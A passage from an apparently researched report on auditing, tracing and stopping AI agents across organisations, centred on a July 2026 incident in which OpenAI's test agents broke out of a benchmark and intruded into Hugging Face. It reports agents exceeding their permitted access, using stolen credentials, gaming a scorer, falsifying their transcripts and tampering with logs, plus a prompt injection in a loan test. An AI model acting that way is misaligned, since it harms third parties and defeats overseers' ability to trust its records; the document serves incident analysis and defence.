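Whether the hardware assumption holds depends partly on who has physical access to the machine. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published *TEE.fail*, a physical attack on the memory of current Intel and AMD servers. SecurityWeek reported that the equipment cost under $1,000 and that the attack also broke attestation for Nvidia's GPUs. Intel acknowledged that two similar attacks on older memory could be used against its attestation keys. Someone with such a key could sign a report for software that never ran inside a TEE.

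AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix because physical attacks are outside the scope of its protection. Intel took the same position on scope in its *TEE.fail* notice (2025). Vendors usually do fix flaws that can be attacked through software. AMD released fixes for a flaw that a malicious hypervisor could exploit (*SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*), and in February 2026 it released fixes for further server flaws that it and outside auditors had found (AMD, 2026). But in its *TDXRay* notice, AMD classes attacks that infer a program's activity from its pattern of memory use as known and out of scope.

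This matters more for C than for B, because the company can lock its own server room, but the people with physical access to C work for the provider or its data centre. An attestation from C can protect against an intruder in the provider's software, but not against an insider with the equipment and time.

Even on sound hardware, the measurement may leave out the code or data that matters most. In the system by Jin and colleagues, the TEE measures the wrapper before the wrapper loads the agent, so it doesn't measure the agent. An agent that could run commands inside the TEE might bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers add only prompts, not executable code, after the measurement. On B, the rules file for spotting duplicates determines which customers the script deletes, but a measurement of the programs may not include that file. Fedorkow and colleagues add that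 a matching measurement doesn't show that the package was the right one for the job.

An approved program may also work badly. Jin and colleagues warn that proving a guardrail ran does not prove safety. Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails they tested, caught only 54% of unsafe content. B's logging component might record each database command but not which rows the command removed, and every quote would still match.

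The remaining assumption often fails for agents because they rely on outside services. The agents that Jin and colleagues tested called models through outside APIs, so their reports identify the code that made each call but not the model that replied. Omega avoids this by running the model on protected hardware, but the agent's tools may still run elsewhere. If D ran on Omega, the log would show that D asked the document service to change a figure, but the company would need the service's record to confirm the change. If B's database is on a separate server, the company needs a quote from that server too.

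### The same program with different customers

Attestation identifies the program that ran, but the program's effect also depends on its inputs. Recall the two executions of the clean-up script: in *e*₁ all the matching records are duplicates, and in *e*₂ four thousand of them belong to real people. B runs the same software in both, so

*m*(*e*₁) = *m*(*e*₂).

The quotes could be identical apart from the nonce and other details of the request, so the monitor can't use them to tell a good clean-up from a harmful one.

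If the report also included *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*), where *x* is the original customer table and *r* is the cleaned one, it would differ between the two cases. The hash would prevent anyone from substituting other tables later, but it wouldn't show which customers are missing. An investigator would need both tables and some way to tell which of the deleted records belonged to real people.

A language model can also produce different outputs from the same program and input, so Otsuka and colleagues note that a credential verifying what an agent is can't guarantee what it will do. Sokolov adds that even a perfect attestation doesn't show whether anyone authorised an action.

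In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) try to attest the agent's behaviour as well. Their system, AEGIS, is for computing clusters, where many machines share a job scheduler. Sensors on each machine record the agent's system calls and regularly send signed evidence to a central verifier. The verifier compares this evidence with limits on the agent's files, network destinations, tools and data volume, and can suspend or end the job. With evidence sent every second, AEGIS detected all four kinds of attack in the main test, with a median delay of less than a second. In another test, the limits alone caught 75% of attacks, and adding known attack patterns raised this to 100%.

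AEGIS needs control of the whole cluster, so only C's operator could use it to monitor the report job. The company could run similar checks on B, but the clean-up script would probably pass them. The script had permission to change the customer table, so it could delete all four thousand real customer records without opening a forbidden file or contacting an unknown server.

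## Joining records held by different organisations

In the running example, the company knows that C and D are working for it, so it knows whom to ask for their records. An organisation that an agent enters uninvited may not know whose agent it was. Hugging Face was in this position in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's production systems. The agents worked through a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code) that a customer of the cloud company Modal had set up. Several organisations each held part of the record. A week passed between the agents' last recorded action at Hugging Face and the conversation that connected its records with OpenAI's.

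### Who held which records

The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the relevant activity began on 8 July, and the compromise of Hugging Face's systems took place from 11 to 13 July. The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, which did most of the work.

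| Where the records were | What they contained | What they left out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research systems | Transcripts, including the agents' reasoning | Effects at Hugging Face that no output reported |
| OpenAI's package service, which supplies software to agents | Messages the agents left for one another | A reliable author for each message |
| The hosted sandbox | Logs of the agents' commands | The company and model behind them |
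| Hugging Face | Logs from its API and data-processing machines | The company and model behind the activity |
| A storage service that OpenAI calls Organization 1 | Files and credentials the agents had put in one user's account | Most of what the agents did with them |
| A public link-shortening service | Links containing pieces of the agents' scripts | Whether the scripts ran |

Hugging Face published its reconstruction of the intrusion, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. The security writer Schneier (2026) quotes its summary at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. The reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. Hugging Face's replay page, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, gives the exact count as 17,613 actions.

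This reconstruction started with logs that Hugging Face retrieved from the hosted sandbox. Its staff used them to identify the agents' shell commands and submissions to the evaluation, then matched these with Hugging Face's own platform logs. The sandbox logs contained the requests and the platform logs contained traces of their effects, much like the records on A and B in the running example. But the sandbox belonged to another company's customer, and Hugging Face got its logs only because it was stopping the intrusion, so an auditor can't normally count on such access.

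More records turned up in September. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes how outside researchers found links that the agents had created with a public link-shortening service. The researchers collected the links from the period of the attack and decoded more than 80,000 pieces of code. Hugging Face knew that the agents had used such services but didn't know about this list of links, which had been public for over two months. It said the code duplicated material it already had. That is reassuring about its reconstruction, but the discovery shows that the main investigators had no complete list of places to look.

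### How the two investigations met

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. By then it had more than 17,000 recorded events, but according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it didn't know which model was behind them. It thought the attacker might have used a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer that wanted to know whether the intrusion had affected its own data.

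On 19 July, OpenAI's security monitoring flagged unusual identity-related activity connected with the package service. Responders linked the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation but had no indication yet that it was related to Hugging Face. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among the files from the Organization 1 account and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion into its own systems. It also told OpenAI that the package service's hostname and the same Organization 1 account had appeared in its investigation. Willison (2026) summarises a talk OpenAI gave in August in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, and describes this exchange as the point when OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

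Write *I*<sub>O</sub> for the set of identifiers in OpenAI's records and *I*<sub>H</sub> for the set in Hugging Face's. Investigators can join the two sets of records through

*I*<sub>O</sub> ∩ *I*<sub>H</sub>,

which here contained credentials, a hostname and an account. How much a match proves depends on who else could have used the identifier.

A long random credential won't appear in two places by chance, but two unrelated intruders could steal the same one, so OpenAI says only that the matching credentials made it "possible" that there was a single incident. The storage account has a similar weakness as evidence, because the agents had entered it with a credential that was already public. The hostname is probably the strongest evidence of the three, since an unrelated intruder would have little reason to leave traces of OpenAI's internal package service at Hugging Face. All three would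 be unlikely to match if there had been two separate incidents.

Records can also be matched on identifiers that weren't created for tracing, such as credentials and file addresses. An adversarial agent can drop or forge a trace identifier and still do its work, but it can't log in without a credential or fetch a file without an address. Investigators of adversarial agents will therefore often get better results by matching on what the agent needs for its task. These matches connect organisations or accounts, but they rarely connect a single action with a single run.

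The comparison might have happened earlier. Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July listed no hostnames or accounts that other companies could look up in their own records. If Hugging Face had already found the hostname by 17 July and mentioned it when OpenAI got in touch, OpenAI could have recognised it two days before its own alert. Companies have reasons not to publish such details during an investigation, but they can share them privately with anyone who contacts them.

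### One attacker or 700 agents

Hugging Face's summary mostly describes the work of "the agent", as if there were only one. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had taken part in the attack. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, where they studied about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the package service.

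Hugging Face could establish what happened in its systems without telling the agents apart, but only OpenAI's records could connect a message or command with a particular run. An overseer would therefore need OpenAI's records to find out how many runs went wrong, or which ones.

Joining the records took some work even at OpenAI. OpenAI had deliberately given many research workloads the same credential for the package service. It removed the credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, before the attack on Hugging Face, and does not report that sharing it slowed the investigation. But the shared credential alone could not have identified which agent wrote each of the earlier messages, which began in May. From 8 July the agents exchanged messages through a part of the service that required no login, so removing the credential did not solve this problem.

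That left the names the agents gave themselves, which were easy to misread. METR at first mistook part of one agent's name for a project phase. A better method was to search the transcripts for the action that wrote each message. METR tried this with a random sample of 100 messages and concluded that agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity. Many transcripts had gaps, so the actual records covered a bit over 90%.

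The transcripts also had no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct them within the available time and computing budget, so METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Hugging Face's 17,613 actions took place over about 108 hours, or about 163 an hour. If an estimated time could be wrong by ten minutes in either direction, the window would contain an average of about

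163 × 20/60 ≈ 54

actions. An investigator who wanted to connect one of them with a run would need the text of the command as well, and hundreds of agents were sharing commands with each other. A timestamp on every tool call would have cost OpenAI almost nothing.

The agents used exposed credentials that belonged to Hugging Face's users, so investigators at Hugging Face who relied on the account names in a log could trace the activity to someone who had nothing to do with the attack.

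The two sets of records also led to different accounts of the motive. Hugging Face inferred that the agent wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions. METR read the agents' reasoning and concluded that they seemed mainly to want to understand how the automated scorer worked. Many of them already believed that their tasks had no legitimate solution. If METR is right, moving the solutions somewhere safer would have removed only part of the motive. Hugging Face could not find this out from its own logs because it had no access to the agents' reasoning.

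### Records within reach of the agents

Investigators found that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. METR counted at least 96 cases among about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%, and expects the true share to be somewhat higher. All the cases it noticed were small, easy-to-spot tests. METR looked for subtler falsification and found none, but can't rule it out.

OpenAI reports that models tried to tamper with their outputs and message logs, but that no attempt it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that agents altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave METR. OpenAI's graders and monitors may have read another copy that the agents couldn't reach, but METR guesses that a model checking the agents' work would have read transcripts like the ones METR received. OpenAI's statement also covers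 only the attempts it observed. METR doesn't comment on the claim because it hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publishing its own.

Records from other organisations can help to show whether an agent's transcript is accurate. If a transcript shows a harmless command but Hugging Face's log shows that the agent requested private data at that moment, the transcript is probably false. This check works best when the agents could not reach the second record, but they could reach some of the July records. They had administrator rights on at least one of Hugging Face's own machines and on the hosted sandbox, whose logs Hugging Face used as the starting point for its reconstruction. OpenAI copied the agents' messages from the package service on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access there. METR thinks it unlikely that agents materially changed the messages, because it saw them try to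 edit or delete some but never saw them succeed.

Hugging Face's matching of sandbox logs with platform logs is valuable because an agent would have had to alter both consistently to hide an action. The matching can't reveal actions missing from both. The summary's wording reflects this limit, describing the 17,600 actions as those that Hugging Face was able to recover.

### AI models as readers of the evidence

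The amount of evidence was itself a problem. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's observation that agents increase "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret". Many of the transcripts that METR studied ran to millions of tokens, so people could read only small parts of them.

Both investigations used AI models for most of the reading, and both ran into the models' safety filters. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but the providers blocked its requests because the requests contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines, and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually have taken days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. METR had similar trouble until OpenAI gave it access to GPT-5.6 Sol without the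 cybersecurity filters.

GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR used about $400,000 of free credits to run it and warns that it made mistakes, some of which went unnoticed for a while. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied but isn't confident that it would have noticed a lie.

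A different model would have reduced this worry, though it might have made other mistakes. At a minimum, people should check a random sample of the underlying records, because the passages a model selects for them may leave out what the model missed.

### An alarm more than a day earlier

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of agents' reasoning. It says its current system would have detected the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running in July. The first confirmed disclosure of data from a Hugging Face machine came at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, so staff would have received the page by early on 10 July.

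The claim is plausible because the agents began leaving messages for each other on 8 July, and METR found that they often discussed cheating openly in their reasoning. If OpenAI ran its present monitor on the original transcripts, an early alert would show that the transcripts contained enough evidence and that the monitor could recognise it. But OpenAI doesn't explain how it tested this or how often the monitor raises false alarms. It also built the present system after studying the incident, so success on that incident is weak evidence of how the monitor would do on a new one.

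METR says OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, so even a low rate of false alarms matters. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of 20,000 harmless runs, staff would have 200 false alarms to check, and a real incident could easily wait behind them. A more convincing test would include both ordinary runs and incidents that nobody had used to design the monitor, and would report how many alerts staff received.

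An alert doesn't guarantee action either. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's responders to suspicious network activity. They traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using the package service as an improvised message board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. After an outage a week later, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand the significance of the message board. So even within one company, one team's record did not reach the people who needed it. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, which addresses this failure more directly than a better detector would.

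Hugging Face stood to be harmed, but only OpenAI could have run such a monitor, because only OpenAI could read the reasoning that contained the earliest evidence. A potential victim therefore depends on the agent's operator to check its own records and warn others about what it finds.

### Proposals for identifiers and activity logs

Chan and colleagues had proposed ways to close this gap two years earlier. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) considers three measures: identifiers that show which agent is involved in an interaction, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. A companion proposal, *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), attaches an identifier to each instance of a system, such as a single chat session. Chan and colleagues compare these to aircraft identifiers, which can pick out a particular Boeing 747 and also help investigators find information about others of the same type.

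An investigator could then find out whom to contact about an agent, which is what Hugging Face needed to know on 16 July. But an identifier would probably not have helped in July, because the agents were using other people's accounts and had no reason to present one. A service could refuse agents without identifiers, but it would first have to recognise them as agents. Identifiers are more useful when agents make mistakes, as in most reported accidents. If the agent on A deletes the wrong records through somebody else's service, the service's staff could see at once whom to call.

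Chan and colleagues describe activity logs that vary in how much they reveal and how intrusive they are. They also consider who could keep the logs when a person runs an agent without a large developer. Providers of computing power and of the services that agents use could keep some of them. In July, for example, the hosted sandbox's logs filled a gap left by both OpenAI's and Hugging Face's platform records. However, a computing provider may see only that a customer's machine was busy, and customers often rent these machines so that nobody else can look inside.

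*Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, by Ezell and colleagues, asks which records would help explain an incident once it has happened. It divides the possible causes into three groups. *System* factors come from how developers built and trained the agent, *contextual* factors from its task and surroundings, and *cognitive* factors from how it understood and reasoned about them. The July incident has examples of each:

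| Factor | In the July incident | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training had rewarded some runs for probing their environment | OpenAI's training records |
| Contextual | Some tasks were probably impossible, and other agents offered help with cheating | Task descriptions, past scores and the agents' messages |
| Cognitive | Agents wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had found an answer | The agents' reasoning |

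A simple comparison of records can explain a lot, as the contextual factor shows. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. This is strong evidence that impossible tasks helped draw agents into the scheme, though hard tasks also gave agents more time to come across it.

OpenAI held all the evidence in the table. Hugging Face's record of 17,600 actions shows in detail how the intrusion proceeded but little about why. Ezell and colleagues therefore separate what an incident report should include from what developers and deployers should retain and show to investigators on request. They list activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools it used. This separation lets a company keep sensitive records out of a public report while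 still making them available to investigators.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities in AI safety, also covers audit trails that cross organisations. None of these documents requires a company to keep any records.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act does impose duties to keep logs, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, and some used in regulated products such as medical devices. Three articles matter most here:

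- **Article 12** requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and let providers and deployers monitor how the system works.
- **Article 19** requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep these logs for at least six months, unless other law says otherwise.
- **Article 26** sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system.

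Articles 19 and 26 require a party to keep only the logs under its control. If the agent in the running example were a high-risk system, the company would have to keep its logs on A and probably those it controls on B, but it would not have to obtain D's logs. D's owner would have its own duty to keep logs only if D also counted as a high-risk system. The limit is understandable, because a company can't keep logs it doesn't have, but it means the articles don't close the gaps between organisations' records.

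Article 12 of the EU AI Act doesn't require identifiers that another organisation could match, so two companies could both comply and still have no reliable way to connect their logs. Article 21 lets a competent authority request the logs from a provider, but the Act doesn't give the same right to another company that the system has harmed.

The six-month minimum would have been long enough in July, because the first file in the package service that OpenAI traced to its agents dates from 20 April, three months before the two companies made the connection. But an agent that hid its work better might go unnoticed for more than six months.

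None of these duties applied to the incident. They were originally due to begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses. An amendment in force since 27 July has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for those uses and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Even with the original dates, a similar evaluation in the autumn would probably have been exempt, because the Act generally excludes research and testing on a model before its release, and OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the work. So the Act leaves out internal tests of the most capable models, where developers may have deliberately switched off safeguards.

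### Privacy, confidentiality and who may read the records

Records that are more useful to an investigator can also do more damage if someone misuses them. Joined records could expose a user's private life, as in Flanagan's example of the secret job interview. Chan and colleagues also worry about concentration of power, because a government or large company that collected everybody's agent logs could use them for much more than safety.

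Logs can also endanger the organisation they describe. The links that the outside researchers found contained credentials and details of Hugging Face's internal systems. Before publishing its dataset, Swarm traces removed both, removed usernames at Hugging Face's request, and withheld material that nobody had yet decoded. Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials, which someone who found the links could otherwise have used for a second break-in.

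Developers also have trade secrets to protect. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version and removed some details of how it had trained the research model.

Investigators can meet part of these objections by sharing less. The link made on 20 July needed a few identifiers and no transcripts. Companies can even compare identifiers without revealing their full lists. Each company computes

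*H*(*k* ‖ *x*)

for every identifier *x* in its records, where *H* is a hash function and *k* is a secret that the two companies share. They then exchange the results and look for equal values. This protects long random credentials, which nobody can guess. It works less well for hostnames, because either company could hash millions of likely names and search for them in the other's list. A private set intersection, a protocol that reveals only the items two lists have in common, restricts each company to guesses that it includes in its own list.

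A match shows that two incidents are connected, but someone has to read the transcripts to find out why they happened. To allow this, OpenAI had METR's team work on its premises with transcripts that OpenAI attested were unredacted. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, and METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions. Outside readers can't check the removed passages, but they at least have the judgement of someone who saw them.

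The weakness of this arrangement is that OpenAI decided what METR could examine. The period it chose ended on 13 July, which excluded the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. At first it supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI provided 1,196 from a broader search, and METR substantially revised its report. METR praises OpenAI's openness and stands by its own conclusions, but says it knew its findings might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected its judgement calls about drafting and redaction. A legal right of access would make investigators less dependent on invitations, though a company compelled to give access might volunteer less.

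The objections also don't apply equally to every agent. OpenAI reports that the July activity had no impact on customer data, and the transcripts came from agents working on benchmark tasks, so reading them exposed few people's private lives. The main obstacle there was commercial secrecy, which an inspector bound to confidentiality can respect. With a personal assistant, the developer may have little to hide, but the user does. It therefore makes sense to keep detailed logs of powerful agents under test for a long time, and to keep less about assistants unless an incident gives a reason to preserve more.

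In the running example, the company can settle most of this with D's owner before it delegates anything. Their contract could require D's owner to keep its logs for a year, record the company's task identifier with each action, and let an agreed outside investigator read the relevant logs after an incident. Hugging Face had no such agreement covering OpenAI's agents, and no organisation can sign one with every company whose agents might act on its machines uninvited. For those cases, an organisation needs the law, or at least a contact at each large developer who will check a hostname the same day they are asked.

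## Stopping and undoing work that runs elsewhere

Once an organisation has found out whose agent is acting on its machines, somebody still has to stop the work. In the running example, ending the agent's process would not stop the script on B, the job at C or the subtask at D.

### Orphaned work

On one machine, an administrator can usually end a program and everything it started, because a single kernel tracks all of it. No kernel tracks work across machines, so after the agent is stopped, the script on B keeps running, C's scheduler still starts the job at 02:00, and D keeps working until it finishes or accepts a cancellation.

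Researchers studied a similar problem in remote procedure calls, where a program runs a procedure on another machine and waits for the result. If the caller's machine crashes, the procedure may keep running even though nothing is waiting for its result. Nelson (1981), in *Remote Procedure Call*, defines an orphan as a remote call with an ancestor on a crashed machine. If A calls B and B calls C on A's behalf, and A's machine then crashes, both calls become orphans. Nelson describes three main remedies.

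In the first method, extermination, each machine keeps a list of the machines it has called, in storage that survives a crash. When it restarts, it sends each machine on the list a request to abort its old calls, and those machines forward the request to any they called in turn. This adds almost no overhead in normal operation. But a machine that is down or cut off can't confirm that it has aborted anything, so the recovery may never finish.

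Expiration avoids that problem by giving each call a time limit, which any further calls inherit. Every machine aborts expired work by itself, without a message from the caller. If the limit is too short, though, it kills good work. In Nelson's version, calls last at most *I* and each machine looks for expired ones once every *I*. If the clocks differ by at most *ε*, a restarting machine must wait

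2*I* + *ε*

before it can be sure that its orphans are gone. For a five-minute limit and clocks within a second of each other, that is 10 minutes and 1 second.

The third remedy uses epochs, which are numbered periods. When extermination fails, the machine that attempted it declares a new epoch and includes its number in its messages. Any machine that receives a higher number than its own aborts all the work it is doing for others, including work that somebody still wants. A less drastic version first checks whether each call's parent is still there, but the checks eventually spread to every machine in the network. Nelson prefers extermination with expiration as a backup, but didn't implement either.

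All three have equivalents for agents. To exterminate an agent's remote work, the company needs a list of job numbers and task identifiers, which a gateway can keep. For expiration, the agent program can start the script under `timeout`, a Linux command that ends a program after a set period. Replacing every key that any agent holds resembles starting a new epoch, but it also interrupts the agents doing nothing wrong.

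The caller of a procedure waits for the reply, so if the caller has gone, the work is probably unwanted. But an agent's background work may still be wanted after the agent has gone. The company wants the 02:00 job to run after the agent has finished normally, but not after somebody has stopped the agent. The agent's absence doesn't show the remote machine which of these happened, so the company needs to send an explicit stop order or set a rule in advance.

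### Leases

A lease gives its holder a right for a limited time. Unless the lease is renewed, the right ends without a stop message. In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) designed them for computers that keep copies of a server's files. While a computer holds a lease on a file, it can read its copy without asking the server whether the file has changed. The server delays any change until each leaseholder has approved it or that leaseholder's lease has run out. If a leaseholder crashes, the server has to wait for it only until its lease runs out.

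A longer lease means a longer wait after a crash, and a shorter one means more renewals. If the holder uses the file *R* times a second and the lease lasts *t* seconds, the traffic, relative to asking the server every time, is

1 / (1 + *Rt*).

Gray and Cheriton measured 0.864 reads a second, so a ten-second lease reduced this traffic to about 10%. Longer leases saved little more.

The script on B could hold a lease that it renews every 30 seconds. The company could then stop the script by refusing the next renewal, even if nobody could log in to B. This works only if something enforces the lease. A network fault that blocked renewal would also stop a clean-up that was running correctly.

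The design notes of RAMCloud, a storage system, discuss how to stop "zombies", servers that the system has given up on but that still answer requests. One option is a lease of 750 milliseconds, after which a server that can't renew it must stop. With 100,000 servers renewing every half second, the central coordinator would have to handle 200,000 renewals a second, using at least 20% of its capacity. A lease also relies on the zombie to stop itself. An adversarial agent could remove the lease check from its script, so it is better to have the check done by the database that the script changes.

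### How many calls can follow a stop order

An access token works like a lease on a service. Suppose the company orders a stop and the authorisation server issues no more tokens, but the service accepts any token that has a valid signature and hasn't expired. Anyone with a copy can keep making calls. That might be an agent whose process is still running, or a script on B that received a token from it. If the calls come at a rate *λ* and the token lasts for *L*, the number of calls after the order is at most

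*N* = *λL*.

At 20 calls a minute, a 60-minute token allows up to

20 × 60 = 1,200 calls,

and a five-minute token allows up to 100. The worst case is a stop order just after the agent has received a new token. If the order comes at a random point in the token's life, the average is half as many. The bound covers calls and not harm, and the coding agent that deleted a production database needed only one call.

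Shorter-lived tokens create more renewal traffic. An agent that works all day renews a 60-minute token 24 times and a five-minute token 288 times. For 1,000 agents, that is 288,000 renewals a day instead of 24,000. Even so, by Gray and Cheriton's formula, five-minute tokens generate only about 1% of the traffic the service would need to check every call with the authorisation server.

The effect on availability is probably more serious. If the authorisation server is down for ten minutes, every agent with a five-minute token loses access. Only about one in six agents with 60-minute tokens would, assuming their expiry times are evenly spread and they renew at the last moment. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* page for Power Platform lists fewer renewals as a benefit of long-lived tokens, because renewing less often makes the service more resilient.

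### Revoking a token early

The company can also revoke a token before it expires. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines a standard request for this and explains why its effect depends on the kind of token. Some tokens are only references that the service has to look up with the authorisation server on every call, so revocation takes effect at the next lookup. Other tokens contain all the information the service needs, so the service may never contact the authorisation server. It will then accept a revoked token until the token expires, unless it learns of the revocation some other way.

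Some authorisation servers can revoke only refresh tokens, which a client exchanges for new access tokens. Revoking one prevents renewal, but the current access token still works, so the 1,200-call bound applies in full.

Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* page says that without this feature, Azure DevOps, a service for software teams, might take up to an hour to detect that a user's account had been deleted. With it, Azure DevOps and Entra ID, Microsoft's identity system, exchange information about such events. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) explains that a service can then refuse a token whose signature and lifetime are still valid.

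This is quick, but according to Petri's *Understanding and Exploring Continuous Access Evaluation for Azure Active Directory*, Microsoft says the events can take up to 15 minutes to arrive, enough time for 300 calls at the rate above. Because revocation no longer depends on expiry, Microsoft also lets these tokens last much longer. Office 365 IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) gives a maximum of 28 hours, compared with the usual 60 to 90 minutes. That is reasonable if the service acts on revocation events, but if it ignored them, a stolen 28-hour token would allow 33,600 calls.

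During an incident, responders may not know which tokens an agent has. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a standard request that would let a security tool ask an authorisation server to revoke all of a user's tokens. In the running example, this would revoke even tokens that nobody had listed, but it would also interrupt everything else Maya or Omar was doing.

### Jobs that the service has already accepted

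Expiry and revocation block new calls but may not affect work that a service has already accepted. C checked the agent's API key when the agent submitted the job, and its scheduler may not check it again at 02:00. B checks an SSH certificate only at login, so the script keeps running after the certificate expires.

C could check at 02:00 whether the grant behind the job was still valid, but the company can't force it to. The company can, however, control the job's access to the customer table. If the job needs a password for the database on B, the company can disable that password and the job will fail.

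Responders should cancel the job before revoking the company's only key for C, because they may not be able to cancel it afterward. Alternatively, they can keep a separate administrator's key that no agent can use.

### Undoing the steps of a saga

Stopping the script halfway would leave the customer table half cleaned, unless the script makes all its deletions in one database transaction. In that case, stopping it before the transaction commits leaves the table as it was.

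One transaction for the whole task would be impractical. The database would have to keep the customer records locked until after 02:00, and C and D would have to take part. In 1987 Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed *sagas* for long tasks like this. Each step takes effect at once but has a compensating step that undoes it. If steps *T*₁ to *T*<sub>*k*</sub> have finished and the next one fails, the system runs

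*C*<sub>*k*</sub>, …, *C*₂, *C*₁,

where *C*<sub>*i*</sub> compensates for *T*<sub>*i*</sub>. In the running example, the company would take down the report, discard the figures and then restore the customers.

Compensation doesn't return everything to its earlier state, because other people may have made changes in the meantime. If staff added 50 new customers on B that evening, restoring the whole table from the afternoon's backup would delete them, so the company should put back only the records that the script wrongly deleted.

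### Janus

Arslan (2026), in *Janus*, applies sagas to AI agents. Every step in an agent's plan has a declared type of effect. Some steps have no outside effect, and some are directly reversible. Others have a registered compensating action, such as a refund for a payment. Janus separates irreversible steps into those it can hold back and those that take effect as soon as they run. Any step with an outside effect needs either a compensation or a gate, a check that can refuse it. A gated step works like this:

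1. The agent proposes the step and declares the relevant facts, such as the amount of a payment.
2. Janus adds the proposal to a signed hash-chained log. If the gate requires an answer from a person or a checking program, Janus records that too.
3. The gate decides using only what is in the log, and Janus records the decision.
4. The step goes ahead only after the decision is safely stored.
5. If a later step fails, Janus runs the compensations in reverse order.

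Muruaga's gateway also records its evidence before an action. In Janus, an auditor with the log and a public key can recompute each decision without rerunning the model.

Crashes are a particular danger for sagas because software that fails just after a payment must determine on restart whether to issue a refund. In two sets of tests, Arslan killed the program that coordinates a saga's steps at every point where a saga changed state, 144 times in one set and 81 in the other. Each saga reached the same outcome as it would have without the crash. In a separate test, a later step failed after each of five payments, and Janus refunded all five.

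The main experiment used 50 invented loan applications and a limit of €5,000. A language model read each application and recommended whether to approve it. A plain agent paid out whatever the model approved, while Janus also sent the amount to a separate program that applied the limit. When the model's prompt stated the limit, neither agent paid out a loan above it. When the limit was only in Janus's policy, the model approved six loans above it, and the plain agent paid out all six while Janus paid out none.

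Arslan acknowledges that the same three-line check would also have stopped the plain agent, so the six refusals are weak evidence for Janus's more elaborate design. The design's advantage is that it records what the model proposed and why the payment didn't go ahead.

The gates also depend on what the agent declares. In another test, where a stand-in for the model approved everything, Janus refused all 20 loans with a declared amount above the limit, but paid four whose declared amount didn't match the application. In one of these, an instruction planted in the application had led the model to record a €40,000 request as €4,000. The clean-up script could also get past such a gate by declaring that it was removing duplicates.

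While preparing the experiment, Arslan also found a serious flaw in Janus, which had tied a person's approval to an attempt at a step rather than to the exact proposal. An agent could get approval for a payment of 100, change the amount to 1,000,000 and use the same approval. The audit still passed because each record was valid on its own. The first fix left five ways around it, which Arslan then closed.

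Janus added little delay, a median of 5.39 milliseconds per gated step, but Arslan tested it on a single computer and measured this with one step at a time and an empty log. How well Janus can stop an agent depends on how the agent connects. For tools that use MCP, a proxy holds back the call itself. With the other method, used in the loan experiment, the agent's own program runs the step and could ignore a refusal.

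### Effects that nobody can take back

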